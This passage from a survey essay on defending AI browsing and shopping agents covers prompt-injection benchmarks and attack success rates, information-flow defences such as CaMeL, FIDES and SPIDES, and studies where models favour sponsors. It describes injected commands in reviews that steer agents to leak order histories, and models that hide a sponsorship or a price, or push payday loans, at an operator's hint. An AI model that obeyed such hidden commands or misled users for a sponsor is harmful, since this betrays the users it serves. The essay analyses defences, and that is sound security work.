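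Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is true on the Gray Swan benchmark, which compares models from several developers, but attacks succeeded less often against Sonnet 5 in both the browser and the coding tests. Robustness seems to depend on how a developer trained a particular model and on what the agent is doing, so a customer cannot infer how robust a model is from its general ability.

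### A stronger attacker and a safeguard that backfired

Six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 added a browser test with 110 environments. Red-teamers had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic replayed them against newer ones. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, 2.09% against Opus 5, 0.28% against Sonnet 5 and 6.04% against Fable 5. With both safeguard layers on, only one attempt succeeded across the four models. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and rated them all low in severity.

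Most of the successful attacks counted against Fable 5.1 were actually against older models. Fable 5.1 comes with a separate safeguard against people who want help with hacking or biological weapons. When that safeguard detects something suspicious, it can hand the session to an older model. In the browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came after such a handover, and 20 of those were against Opus 4.8, the model that had done so badly in July.

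The problem was even clearer with coding agents, where Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 was 9.26%, much higher than against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. But Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and none of the attacks worked in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard against misuse by the user had thus weakened the defence against attacks by third parties. Anthropic wrote that it was working on how its classifiers interact.

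Gray Swan also built a stronger version of Shade, training it for longer and on more varied attacks. Probes reduced its success rate per attempt against coding agents from 56.87% to 12.80% on Fable 5.1, from 90.93% to 18.21% on Opus 5, and from 19.47% to 15.76% on Sonnet 5. Even with probes, it found a working attack in at least 35 of the 40 scenarios for each model. Anthropic regards this as a stress test much harsher than real conditions, because the attacker had practised on the test scenarios and got 200 attempts at each. The agents also had no action classifier, which Claude Code now uses by default.

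Still, the results bear on whether the protection from separate layers multiplies. The model is a layer too, since an attack has to get past its training as well as the probes. If the probes failed independently of the model, they would let through about the same share of successful attacks whichever model they protected. They let through about a fifth of the attacks that succeeded against Opus 5, but about four-fifths of those that succeeded against Sonnet 5. A developer who assumed independence and multiplied would have expected an attack success rate of about 4% for Sonnet 5 with probes, but the actual rate was nearly 16%. One explanation is that an attack good enough to get past a robust model is often good enough to get past a probe as well. Another is that the probes work less well with Sonnet 5 for some technical reason.

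### What developers disclose

Most of the numbers in this debate come from Anthropic, which publishes attack success rates per attempt and per scenario, with and without safeguards, for several kinds of agent. Its November system card for Fable 5.2 again has a section on injection, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Early in 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and noted in its headline that one developer publishes numbers on injection. The article also cited an outside test of jailbreaks, in which the user rather than a stranger tries to get round the model's rules. The success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker kept going over several turns, and VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 had no equivalent test. The comparison predates GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

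Perplexity's BrowseSafe results instead measure how well a detector separates malicious pages from safe ones, which helps agent developers, but not how often attacks succeed against the Comet browser as a whole. People choosing between Atlas, Comet and Claude's Chrome extension therefore have no common measure of how well each product resists injection with all its safeguards on.

Detailed disclosure also makes mistakes easier to find and correct. In September, Anthropic reported that Gray Swan had found an error in its earlier coding and computer-use tests. Runs labelled "without thinking" for the newer Claude models had used thinking. The July card had put Opus 5's computer-use rate without thinking at 0.39%. With thinking switched off, as some customers do to save time or money, the rate was 3.57%, about nine times as high.

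### False alarms and users without protection

Every detector sometimes blocks harmless content, and these errors add up when an agent reads many web pages. Zhang and colleagues aimed for a false alarm on 1% of harmless pages, and their published scores imply about 1.7% on the test set. At that rate, if errors were independent, an agent that read 20 harmless pages while comparing purifiers would have a 29% chance of having at least one blocked. Real pages may cause fewer false alarms, because the test pages are full of harmless text that resembles attacks. The researchers suggest that a system that recovers smoothly from interruptions could tolerate a false-alarm rate of 5% or even 10% in order to catch more attacks.

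False alarms are a bigger problem because real attacks are rare. About half of the BrowseSafe test pages were malicious, which is why nearly all of the detector's alarms were correct. If one page in 1,000 were malicious, the same detector would raise about 17 false alarms per 1,000 pages and catch fewer than one real attack on average, so only about one alarm in twenty would be correct. People who see that many false warnings tend to stop reading warnings at all.

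Blocking a whole page because of one suspicious passage also makes sabotage possible. A dishonest seller could post an obvious injection as a review of a rival's purifier. The detector would correctly block the page, but the agent might then recommend something else, so the rival could lose a sale even though the injection failed.

A well-defended agent may also refuse legitimate instructions on web pages. A shop may tell customers to enter a discount code at checkout, or to email a photograph of a damaged item to a particular address. A user who asks for a refund wants the agent to send that photograph, but to the agent the request looks like data theft, because it involves sending a file to an address from a web page. Anthropic's injection results do not include the share of legitimate actions that auto mode blocks. That share matters because a system that blocked everything would also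 have an attack success rate of zero.

These safeguards also do not protect everyone who uses the same model. Anthropic describes its probes and action classifier as features of its own products. Auto mode is available wherever those products connect to Chrome, and Claude Cowork users who leave it off still get the probes. A company that built its own shopping agent on one of these models would have to add safeguards or accept attack success rates closer to those for the model alone, which ranged from under 1% to over 30% in the July test. The company could use BrowseSafe, but attackers can also download it and rewrite an injection until BrowseSafe no longer detects it.

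Neither kind of detector does much to stop a seller who only wants to skew an agent's choice, because there may be no command to find and the purchase looks normal.

### How rare is rare enough

OpenAI's comparison of injection attacks with fraud is reasonable, though limited. Fraudsters and injection attackers both adapt, and defenders can make many of their attacks too difficult or expensive to be worth attempting. The company's stated goal is for people to trust an agent with their browser as they would trust "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

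But whether a success rate is tolerable depends on how many attacks there are and how much harm each one does. Suppose an agent had 10 million users, about as many as Muse, and each encountered one hostile page a year. At a success rate of 3.70%, the figure for Opus 5 alone, 370,000 attacks would succeed. At 0.08%, the figure for Opus 4.8 with both layers, about 8,000 would. Most people would call the problem solved if each of those put an unwanted item in a shopping basket, but regulators would probably shut the product down if each one emptied a bank account. Card fraud is bearable partly because banks can reverse payments and often refund the victim, but nobody can make an email private again after a thief has read it.

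Besides using training and detectors, OpenAI advises users to give agents narrow tasks and as little access to accounts as possible, much as Stuckey did at the launch of Atlas. It also advises them to look carefully at each request to confirm a purchase or an email. Staying logged out helps even when the training and every detector have failed, because an agent without access to the user's email account cannot send a resignation letter from it.

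## The view that security must come from limits on what the agent can do

People in the third camp, many of them systems-security researchers, assume that someone will eventually fool the model. They want all of an agent's protection to come from limits on what it can do, so they design the software around the model so that a fooled model cannot do much harm. For example, logging out of an email account protects it whatever an attacker gets the model to do.

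*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence for browser agents under an extreme assumption. In most of its attack scenarios, the attacker chooses the model's next actions once a stranger's text reaches the model. A defence that works even then does not depend on the model's training, so a customer would not need to know whether Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Mythos 5.

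### The rule that keeps websites apart

Browsers already have a limit of this kind, called the same-origin policy. It stops code on one site from reading another site's pages, so someone with a bank open in one tab does not have to trust a games site open in another. An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number. Two pages on one shop's site normally share an origin, but the http and https versions of the same page do not.

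The same-origin policy restricts only what code on a page does automatically. A person may still copy an address from an email and paste it into a shop's order form. An agent can do the same, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* how this undoes the policy. What the agent reads on one site stays in its context when it opens the next. If the second site contains an injected command to reveal that information, the agent may type it into the page, and the browser will treat this as ordinary typing.

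An agent can also leak data without any attack. For example, a user might ask it to summarise a page into a text box on that page. If the page displays part of another site in a frame, the summary may carry that site's data into the page. Wang and colleagues tested five agentic browsers and six models, and found leaks both with and without an attacker.

Their remedy, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with its origin and keeps that label on whatever the agent writes from it. If the agent tries to enter data from one origin into a page from another, SOPGuard asks the user first. This stopped the leaks in their tests and slowed the agent by only 2% to 6%.

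Zverev and colleagues argue that the boundary between sites is the wrong security boundary for an agent. They built 28 linked websites to test this. In one task, the agent had to carry a product's name from a deals site to a shopping search engine to check a discount against the regular price. SOPGuard interrupted the user in all 25 runs, although the name was no secret. In one attack, a message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into the user's public profile. The address and the profile were on the same site, so SOPGuard never intervened, and the attack worked in all 25 runs. A thief in the purifier example could get past SOPGuard the same way, by having the agent post the order history as a public reply to the review.

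### Fewer powers and fewer sites

A cruder limit is to give the agent fewer powers in the first place. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a guideline for developers who do this. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which quotes it, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
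- it can change something or communicate with the outside world

Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can make models reliably detect and refuse injections. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, a person should supervise any agent that needs all three properties, for instance by approving its actions.

The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but is broader. Willison's third element is a way to send data out, while Meta's also includes the power to change anything, so it covers a command to order ten purifiers. The purifier agent has all three properties. It could not read the reviews without taking in untrusted text, order from the user's accounts without access to them, or do more than recommend a purifier without the power to change anything. The same is true of Meta's own Muse when it buys from a user's account.

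Conffab also describes Meta's diagram of the rule, which labels any combination of two properties "safe". That label is too strong, because an agent that only reads and recommends can still recommend the wrong purifier.

Google limits which sites its Chrome agent can read and act on. For each task, Chrome makes one list of origins that the agent may only read and another of origins where it may also act, according to CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome*. TechBriefly's *Google uses Gemini critic model to monitor Chrome agents* (2025) gives product listings on a shopping site as an example of content the agent may read. The lists include only sites relevant to the task, so an agent buying a purifier should be unable to open the user's email, even if a review contains instructions to do so.

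A second Gemini model, called the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each action the agent proposes serves the user's goal. Google, quoted by 9to5Google, explains that the critic receives only metadata about the action and none of the web page, so a page cannot inject commands into it directly. If the critic vetoes an action, the agent must make a new plan, and after repeated failures the user takes over. Chrome also asks for the user's approval before purchases and before the agent visits banking or medical sites, according to *Google Details Security Measures for Chrome’s Agentic AI Features*.

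Google describes this as a mixture of deterministic and probabilistic defences. The lists of sites are deterministic, so they work the same way every time, while the critic is a model and can misjudge an action. If the hidden command told the agent to post the order history as a public reply, the critic would have to detect it, because the lists must allow the agent to act on the shop's site to buy anything.

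### A planner that cannot read and a reader that cannot act

In 2023, Willison proposed a stricter separation called the dual LLM pattern, which uses two models. The planner takes the user's request and chooses what to do, but never receives text written by strangers. The reader processes that text but has no tools. The software stores the reader's output in variables, which the planner can refer to by name without receiving their contents.

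*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants three emails summarised and the summary sent to a colleague. The planner fetches the emails into one variable, has the reader summarise them into a second, and sends the second to the colleague. A command hidden in one of the emails could spoil the summary, but it could not change the recipient or add a step.

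CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, turns the plan into a program. The planner writes the whole program before the agent reads anything, in a restricted version of the programming language Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs it. A program for the purifier task might look like this:

```
items  = search_shop("bedroom air purifier", max_price=200)
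scores = [ask_reader("How quiet is it, 1 to 5?", i.reviews)
          for i in items]
choice = pick_best(items, scores)
buy(choice, ship_to="home")
```

The hidden command reaches only the reader, in the program's second statement. The reader cannot open the order history, and no line of the program opens it.

Some tasks require private data, so CaMeL has a second protection. Its interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks this against a policy at every tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with a sandbox that either allows email or forbids it. If the sandbox allows email, an injected command can still send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can allow one email and block another because its check depends on the data each one contains.

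The drawback is that the planner cannot revise the program when something unexpected turns up. The program can branch on the reader's answers, but only in ways the planner wrote into it beforehand. This design handles a request such as "do whatever is on today's to-do list" badly, because the steps are in the text that the planner must not see.

### FIDES and its two labels

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time instead. Every piece of data carries two labels. One records whether it is trusted, meaning that no stranger could have tampered with it, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result gets the stricter version of each label:

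trusted(result) = trusted(x) and trusted(y)

readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose only the user and the shop may read the order history, while anyone may read the reviews. Only the user and the shop may read a text based on both, because it draws on the order history. The text is also untrusted, because a stranger wrote the reviews.

The planner's context has the same two labels. FIDES hides data in a variable only if showing it to the planner would make the context's labels stricter. The planner can still read the variable, but the context then takes on the stricter labels, which restricts what the agent can do for the rest of the task.

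Before each tool call, the software applies one or both of these rules, depending on the tool:

- **Trusted action:** a consequential action, such as a purchase, may go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced it.
- **Permitted flow:** data may go only to recipients who are allowed to read it.

Zverev and colleagues use the same rules in SPIDES, but an action that only sends data has to satisfy just one of them. If no stranger's text influenced the decision to send something, the user presumably wanted it sent, even to a new recipient.

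FIDES can also make an exception for very short answers. Suppose a user asks the agent to set up a meeting if any recent email requests one. The planner's next step depends on whether such an email exists, so it sends the reader a query that can return only "yes" or "no". Costa and colleagues consider a one-bit answer unlikely to carry an injected command, so a policy may let the planner act on it.

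### The order history stays where it is

The purifier example shows how the labels work together. Suppose the agent follows the SPIDES rules, and the shop has labelled its reviews as untrusted and its order history as readable only by the user and the shop. Suppose also that the planner opens the variable containing the malicious review and so reads the hidden command.

| Step the agent proposes | Could untrusted text have influenced it? | What the software does |
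|---|---|---|
| Search the shop for purifiers under $200 | No | Allows it |
| Open the variable containing the review | No | Allows it and marks the context as untrusted |
| Click on the order history | Yes | Stops and asks the user |
| Put the order history into an email to a stranger | Yes, and the mail site may not read this data | Stops and asks the user |
| Buy the chosen purifier | Yes | Stops and asks the user |

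The thief gets nothing unless the user approves two steps that aren't part of buying a purifier. The last row is harder to handle because the purchase is exactly what the user asked for, but the review may have affected which purifier the agent chose. The software therefore has to ask the user to approve the purchase too. A looser policy could let the reader return a score from 1 to 5 and allow a purchase based on that score without asking the user.

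### Completed tasks on a simulated office

Costa and colleagues measured how FIDES affects task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging. An unrestricted agent running on GPT-4o completed about 82% of the tasks, while FIDES with its rules switched on completed about 52%. An ordinary agent under the same rules completed even fewer, because once it had read any untrusted text, the rules blocked many of its later actions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, likewise report that FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion on this benchmark by up to 30%.

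In return, the rules stopped every attack that Costa and colleagues counted as real, while 152 attacks succeeded against the unrestricted agent. The rules were meant to block some of the lost tasks, such as following payment instructions in a file. Others failed because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary tool calls. A better model makes fewer of these mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, the advantage of FIDES over an ordinary agent under the same rules grew from 8 percentage points to 16. Both models are now old, so the 30-point loss probably overstates the loss FIDES would cause today.

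### When the planner has not seen the page

One important way AgentDojo is easier than the web is that its tools have clear purposes, such as sending an email, so a planner can write a sensible plan without looking at anything. A browser agent mostly clicks, and a click may open a link or delete an account. To know which, the agent has to look at a page that strangers partly wrote.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) kept the planner from seeing the screen and had it write a plan for everything that might appear there. At each step, the reader describes the screen, a second check compares that description with what the plan allows for, and the interpreter picks the matching branch. An average plan had 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that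 never ran.

The paper reports that this design retains up to 57% of the performance of leading models, but that figure is based on five attempts per task. Without the restriction, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 automatically checked tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop and browser work. The restricted agent completed 62 of those in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 on a single attempt. An agent that buys things may not get five attempts, because a failed one may already have placed an order.

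*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) lets the planner see a page with the untrusted parts, such as reviews and comments, replaced by placeholders. The planner can ask the reader about the hidden text, but the answer has to be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. On ten websites that the researchers built, agents completed about as many tasks as they had without masking, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. They also completed most tasks on GitLab, a real site for software projects, but not those that required text from a comment. When the user could approve such text, the agents performed as well as they had without masking.

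Someone has to mark which parts of a page are untrusted. Nikolić and colleagues would prefer the site's owner to do it, and found that 15 to 30 short rules were enough for each of the three large sites they labelled by hand. They also had a language model label pages from their structure alone, with all the text removed so that an injection could not mislead it. The model missed no groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, about 6% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab, and an attacker could reach the planner through any group it missed.

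*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also does not rely on site owners, and it removes buttons as well as text. A language model decides whether the user's task requires each button, and it is given only the task, the button and the nested containers that hold the button on the page. An agent buying a purifier does not need the order history, so the software would disable that link. The malicious review is in a different part of the page, so it cannot influence the decision. In a sample of more than 1,500 popular sites, only about 0.1% of the paths to buttons and links left an opening for an attacker. Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell only slightly, from 29.9% to 26.6%, but the agent was not very capable even without the defence.

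*ceLLMate* (2025), a sandbox by Meng and colleagues, acts later, on the requests that the browser sends to a website. The site supplies a map of what each request means, and the sandbox blocks requests that the task does not require. Zverev and colleagues object that the sandbox does not track what influenced a permitted request, so an attacker can still manipulate anything within the task's scope.

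SPIDES, published in October, combines several of these ideas. Like Nikolić and colleagues' design, it covers untrusted text, but it also covers private data and lets its reader write free text into a hidden variable. The planner can open a variable if it has to, but stricter labels then apply. The table shows the share of 56 ordinary tasks that agents completed on the 28 test sites, with Nikolić and colleagues' masking design for comparison.

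| Model | No defence | SPIDES | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 86.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 77.1% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 67.1% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 69.3% | 58.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 56.1% |

SPIDES lowered the scores of three models by 5 to 11 percentage points, much less than FIDES had lowered GPT-4o's, though on different tasks. The two Opus models did no worse with it, partly because SPIDES hid passwords and phishing messages that would otherwise have led Anthropic's safety filters to block some tasks. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 53% to 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model, and 5% to 7% against masking. SPIDES roughly doubled the cost of running the agent.

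These are the best results so far for a browser agent with firm limits, but they depend on conditions that the open web does not yet meet. The researchers labeled all the test sites themselves. On the real web, shops would have to label their own pages correctly, and a shop that sells sponsored placements has little reason to mark them as untrusted. The SPIDES figures also assume that the user answers every approval request correctly.

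### Asking the user

SPIDES issued an average of 1.84 approval requests per completed task. Someone who gave it five tasks a day would answer about nine requests daily, or more than 3,000 a year, nearly all of them harmless. People who face that many requests may start approving everything without reading. Costa and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue and give it as a reason not to rely on human approval, but they did not test how often it happens.

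Zverev and colleagues did not test it either, because they simulated the user. In some attacks, the hostile text contained no command, only false data for the agent to rely on. For these, another model judged whether the attacker's data had influenced each action that needed approval, and if it had, the simulated user refused. A real user who sees "Buy this purifier?" does not have that model's judgment to rely on. The attack success rate of zero for SPIDES therefore assumes a perfect approver, and the rate would be higher with someone who clicks "yes" out of habit.

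Kolluri and colleagues accept that approvals are a burden, but argue that these designs can reduce it. Many agents already ask before nearly every consequential action. GitHub's coding assistant, for instance, can read files by itself but needs permission for most other things. Software that tracks labels can skip the question whenever the rules show that an action is safe. Kolluri and colleagues also consider the usual comparison of completed tasks unfair, because the restricted agent must finish without any approvals while the unrestricted agent acts as if someone had approved everything. They propose counting how many tasks an agent completes with at most a given number of approvals.

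Their own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and shows the planner the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES on AgentDojo, and with no approvals allowed it completed up to 9% more tasks. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. That should reduce fatigue, but it makes a mistake more harmful, since a user who vouches for a malicious email has approved everything the agent does because of it.

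### The purchase that the rules permit

Even a user who reads every request would probably approve the purchase of a worse purifier, and the designers of these systems acknowledge that their systems do not solve this problem. Villa and colleagues exclude fake reviews that sway a choice from what Prismata protects against, and regard them as a moderation problem that shops had long before agents existed. When Costa and colleagues counted successful attacks on FIDES, they left out those that only altered the text an agent passed on. Foerster and colleagues show that an attacker can steer a blind planner's program down the wrong branch by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice. They suggest that advertisers, such as pharmaceutical companies, could use related tricks to send agents to their own product pages.

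Nikolić and colleagues describe two versions of the problem. In one, an attacker plants reviews to shift a product's overall rating. Their software limits this by having the reader judge each review separately, so a command in one review cannot change how the reader scores the others. The attacker then needs to control a large share of the reviews, as they would to fool a human shopper. In the other, the agent has to pick one item from several, and the attacker makes the reader give a false answer about one of them, which the software accepts because it has the right form.

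Limiting the reader to short answers does not help much here. A yes or no is enough to decide between two purifiers, even though it is too short to contain a stranger's email address, and choosing one out of ten takes less than four bits. The labels also do not help with the seller's polished description, which barely mentions the price of filters. If the shop vouches for its product listings, the description counts as trusted and goes straight to the planner. If it does not, the reader summarises the description and the slant survives in the summary. The agent still buys the worse purifier, although the order history stays private, because the rules check who wrote a text and where data may go, not whether the text describes the product fairly.

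## The view that persuasion is a market problem that security measures cannot remove

People in the fourth camp think the worse purifier would still sell even if all the defences described so far worked perfectly. Many of them study advertising, consumer law or competition, not computer security. Their argument has three steps:

1. An agent that chooses well must respond to what pages state about price, quality and fit.
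2. Sellers write much of what those pages state.
3. Sellers therefore profit from producing whatever the agent rewards, whether or not it is true.

Nobody gives the agent a command at any point, and the agent never exceeds its permissions.

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of 45 studies on how publishers get AI search engines to cite them, notes that helpful rewriting, text tuned to fool a model and injected commands all reach the engine as changes to what it reads. A detector may catch the commands, but it cannot remove everything a seller wrote to win a sale, because sellers also publish true facts to win sales.

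### A score that a seller can raise

Suppose the agent rates each purifier from 1 to 5 for quietness and for cleaning, and subtracts a point for every $50 the user will spend in the first year:

score = quietness + cleaning − (price + a year of filters) ÷ $50

| | Purifier A | Purifier B in reality | Purifier B as listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quietness | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Cleaning | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Price | $180 | $150 | $150 |
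| A year of filters | $20 | $100 | not stated |
| Score | 4 | 0 | 5 |

Purifier A's seller describes it accurately. Purifier B's seller calls it "whisper-quiet", which is too vague to be plainly false, and leaves out the price of filters. The agent accepts the description and counts only the purchase price, so B scores one point higher than A, although the machine is no better than before. B needed both tricks to win, because the flattering description alone would have raised its score only to 3, and the omission alone only to 2.

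If the agent ignored everything that sellers write, it would know only the prices at checkout and would have to assume an average rating of 3 for quietness and cleaning. A would score 2.4 and B would score 3, so the agent would again choose the worse purifier, this time because it is cheaper to buy. A's maker would also have no way to tell the agent about its quieter fan, so it would have less reason to pay for one.

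A more careful rule is to assume the worst about whatever a seller leaves out. If the agent assumes that B's filters cost $100 a year, B's score falls to 3 and A wins. But B's seller can then claim that the filters cost $30, which raises the score to 4.4, so the rule works only if someone checks the figure.

Economists who study signalling would say that a claim is informative only if it is harder to make when it is false, and talk usually fails this test. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), which studies how agents respond to pressure from users, notes that anyone can vouch for their own reliability at no cost, so a listener learns little from such a claim if the two sides may want different things.

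A warranty can pass the test. Suppose both makers promise to replace any purifier that breaks within five years, and that 5% of A's machines break in that time but 30% of B's do. The promise costs A's maker about $9 per sale and B's maker about $45. If each earns $30 on a sale before replacements, only A's maker can afford to offer it. An agent could then infer from a warranty that a purifier is more reliable, but only if sellers had to honour their warranties, because a seller who plans to disappear next month could offer the same one and avoid paying for most replacements.

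### Writing for the machine that reads

Sellers and publishers already adapt their pages to AI readers. Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term "generative engine optimisation" in 2024. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), they found that adding citations, statistics and authoritative references to a page could make it considerably more visible in AI answers. Those additions help a reader if they are accurate. But the researchers changed only the text, so a seller could use the same method without improving the product.

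Later methods automate the rewriting. *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026) describes work that appended optimised text to product descriptions, and other work that searched for short, natural-sounding passages that would raise a page's ranking. A system called AutoGEO learns an engine's preferences and rewrites pages to match them. According to *From Experience to Skill* (2026), such methods raise visibility while largely preserving the usefulness of the answers. However, the rewriting can still change which product an answer recommends, even if answers remain useful on average.

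*AgenticGEO* (Yuan and Sun, 2026) goes further with a system that keeps developing new rewriting strategies. To save money, the system tries most of them on a small model that predicts how the real engine would respond. OpenAI's automated attacker uses a simulator in much the same way to improve its injections, but a seller can refine its content this way openly, as marketing.

The laboratory results may overstate what a seller can achieve. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) points out that most tests give the engine a fixed set of pages that already includes the rewritten one, whereas a real page first has to get through search and ranking. Visibility also varies with the engine, the date, the user's location and the wording of the question.

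Advertisers have a different problem, because agents overlook many advertisements designed for people. In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) built a copy of an Austrian news site and gave agents tasks such as taking out a subscription. Three of the agents, which mostly read the page's code, never clicked the banners at the side in 120 runs of subscription-related tasks. They used the "Subscribe" link in the header or a strip at the bottom of the page instead. When the researchers laid a proper button over each of two identical banners, the agents clicked the left one every time.

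Nitu and colleagues turned their results into five design principles for advertisers, including buttons that software can recognise, hidden labels and placement at the top left. In one task, the user asked the agent to enter any available prize draw, but entry turned out to require buying a subscription. Agents running on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet bought it every time. The user had supplied card details, so the agents had some reason to think paying was acceptable, and the models tested are now old. Still, sites that depend on advertising have an obvious reason to follow these principles.

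Those advertisements might not reach the user. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes a conflict in which publishers want people to see the advertisements that pay for their pages, agent makers earn nothing by passing them on, and users would probably choose an agent that left them out. The paper suggests either sharing the revenue with agent makers or legally requiring them to pass on the advertisements. Both would make the agent's maker responsible for passing them on, but sharing revenue would also give the maker a reason to prefer pages that pay.

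### When the agent's maker earns from the choice

Agent makers already have such reasons. Meta, for example, plans to charge a fee on sales through Muse. ChatGPT's advertising business reached a rate of $1 billion a year in under 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October it had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August (The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*).

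OpenAI keeps these advertisements apart from ChatGPT's answers, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the system that selects them runs separately from the one that writes replies. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, explains that one language model interprets the conversation to find suitable advertisements and an auction helps decide which to show. Other companies have mostly made similar choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) finds a cautious pattern of clearly labelled advertising units, and notes that Perplexity's help page rules out paid placement among related products.

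This separation works better for a chatbot, which can answer a question and show a labelled advertisement underneath, than for an agent that buys things. An agent asked to buy a purifier has to pick one, and a commission can affect that choice without any advertisement appearing.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington, tested what models do when their operator wants them to favour a sponsor. The researchers had 23 models act as assistants on a flight-booking site, with a system prompt that encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model could choose a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and drew the sponsoring airlines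 at random.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users whose details suggested wealth and 49% of those who seemed poor. Letting the models reason first raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for the wealthier users and lowered it by 9 points for the poorer ones, though that drop was within the margin of error.

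Wu and colleagues also varied the commission and the user's wealth, and fitted a formula to the models' choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price

Here α is the model's general leaning towards the sponsor, β is how much the cost to the user affects its recommendations, and γ is how much the company's income affects them. Most models leaned towards the sponsor and also responded to the user's cost, but they responded less consistently to the commission. This suggests that they were following the operator's hint more than trying to earn the operator money. The researchers caution that models which nearly always recommended the sponsor had little room to respond to a higher commission.

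In a second experiment, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative. The researchers detected no false statements about cost, flight time or stopovers, so a check for lies would have found nothing. On average, though, the models that brought up the sponsored flight left out its price 21% of the time and the sponsorship 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never praised the sponsored flight above the one the user wanted, but it also hardly ever disclosed the sponsorship.

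A third experiment involved a more harmful product, payday loans. The user described serious money troubles, and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders when necessary for the user's benefit. Every frontier model except Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the loans at least 60% of the time.

The study shows that many models would follow sponsorship instructions if a company used them, but not that any company does, because the researchers wrote the instructions themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open models and two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, with wide variation between models. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0% for the open models and from 53.0% to zero for the OpenAI models.

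That defence takes very little effort, although the user has to know to ask. The same group counted payday-loan promotions in 958 of 1,000 replies from the open models and in all 200 from OpenAI's, and it does not expect price comparison to help there. It also found that such percentages are easily distorted. In an early version of its own test, the model that judged the replies ran out of room to answer, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, whereas the original study implied about 65%.

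A chatbot can raise spending even without a sponsor. Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 to buy clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they didn't spend. Those who got help from ChatGPT or Gemini spent more than those who used ordinary search, and a version of ChatGPT told to steer people towards more expensive items raised average spending by more than a euro. Zac and Gal attribute the higher spending partly to the chatbots' tendency to recommend established brands over best sellers. The products bought with a chatbot's help had no better customer ratings, though ratings are an imperfect measure of quality because sellers try to influence them too.

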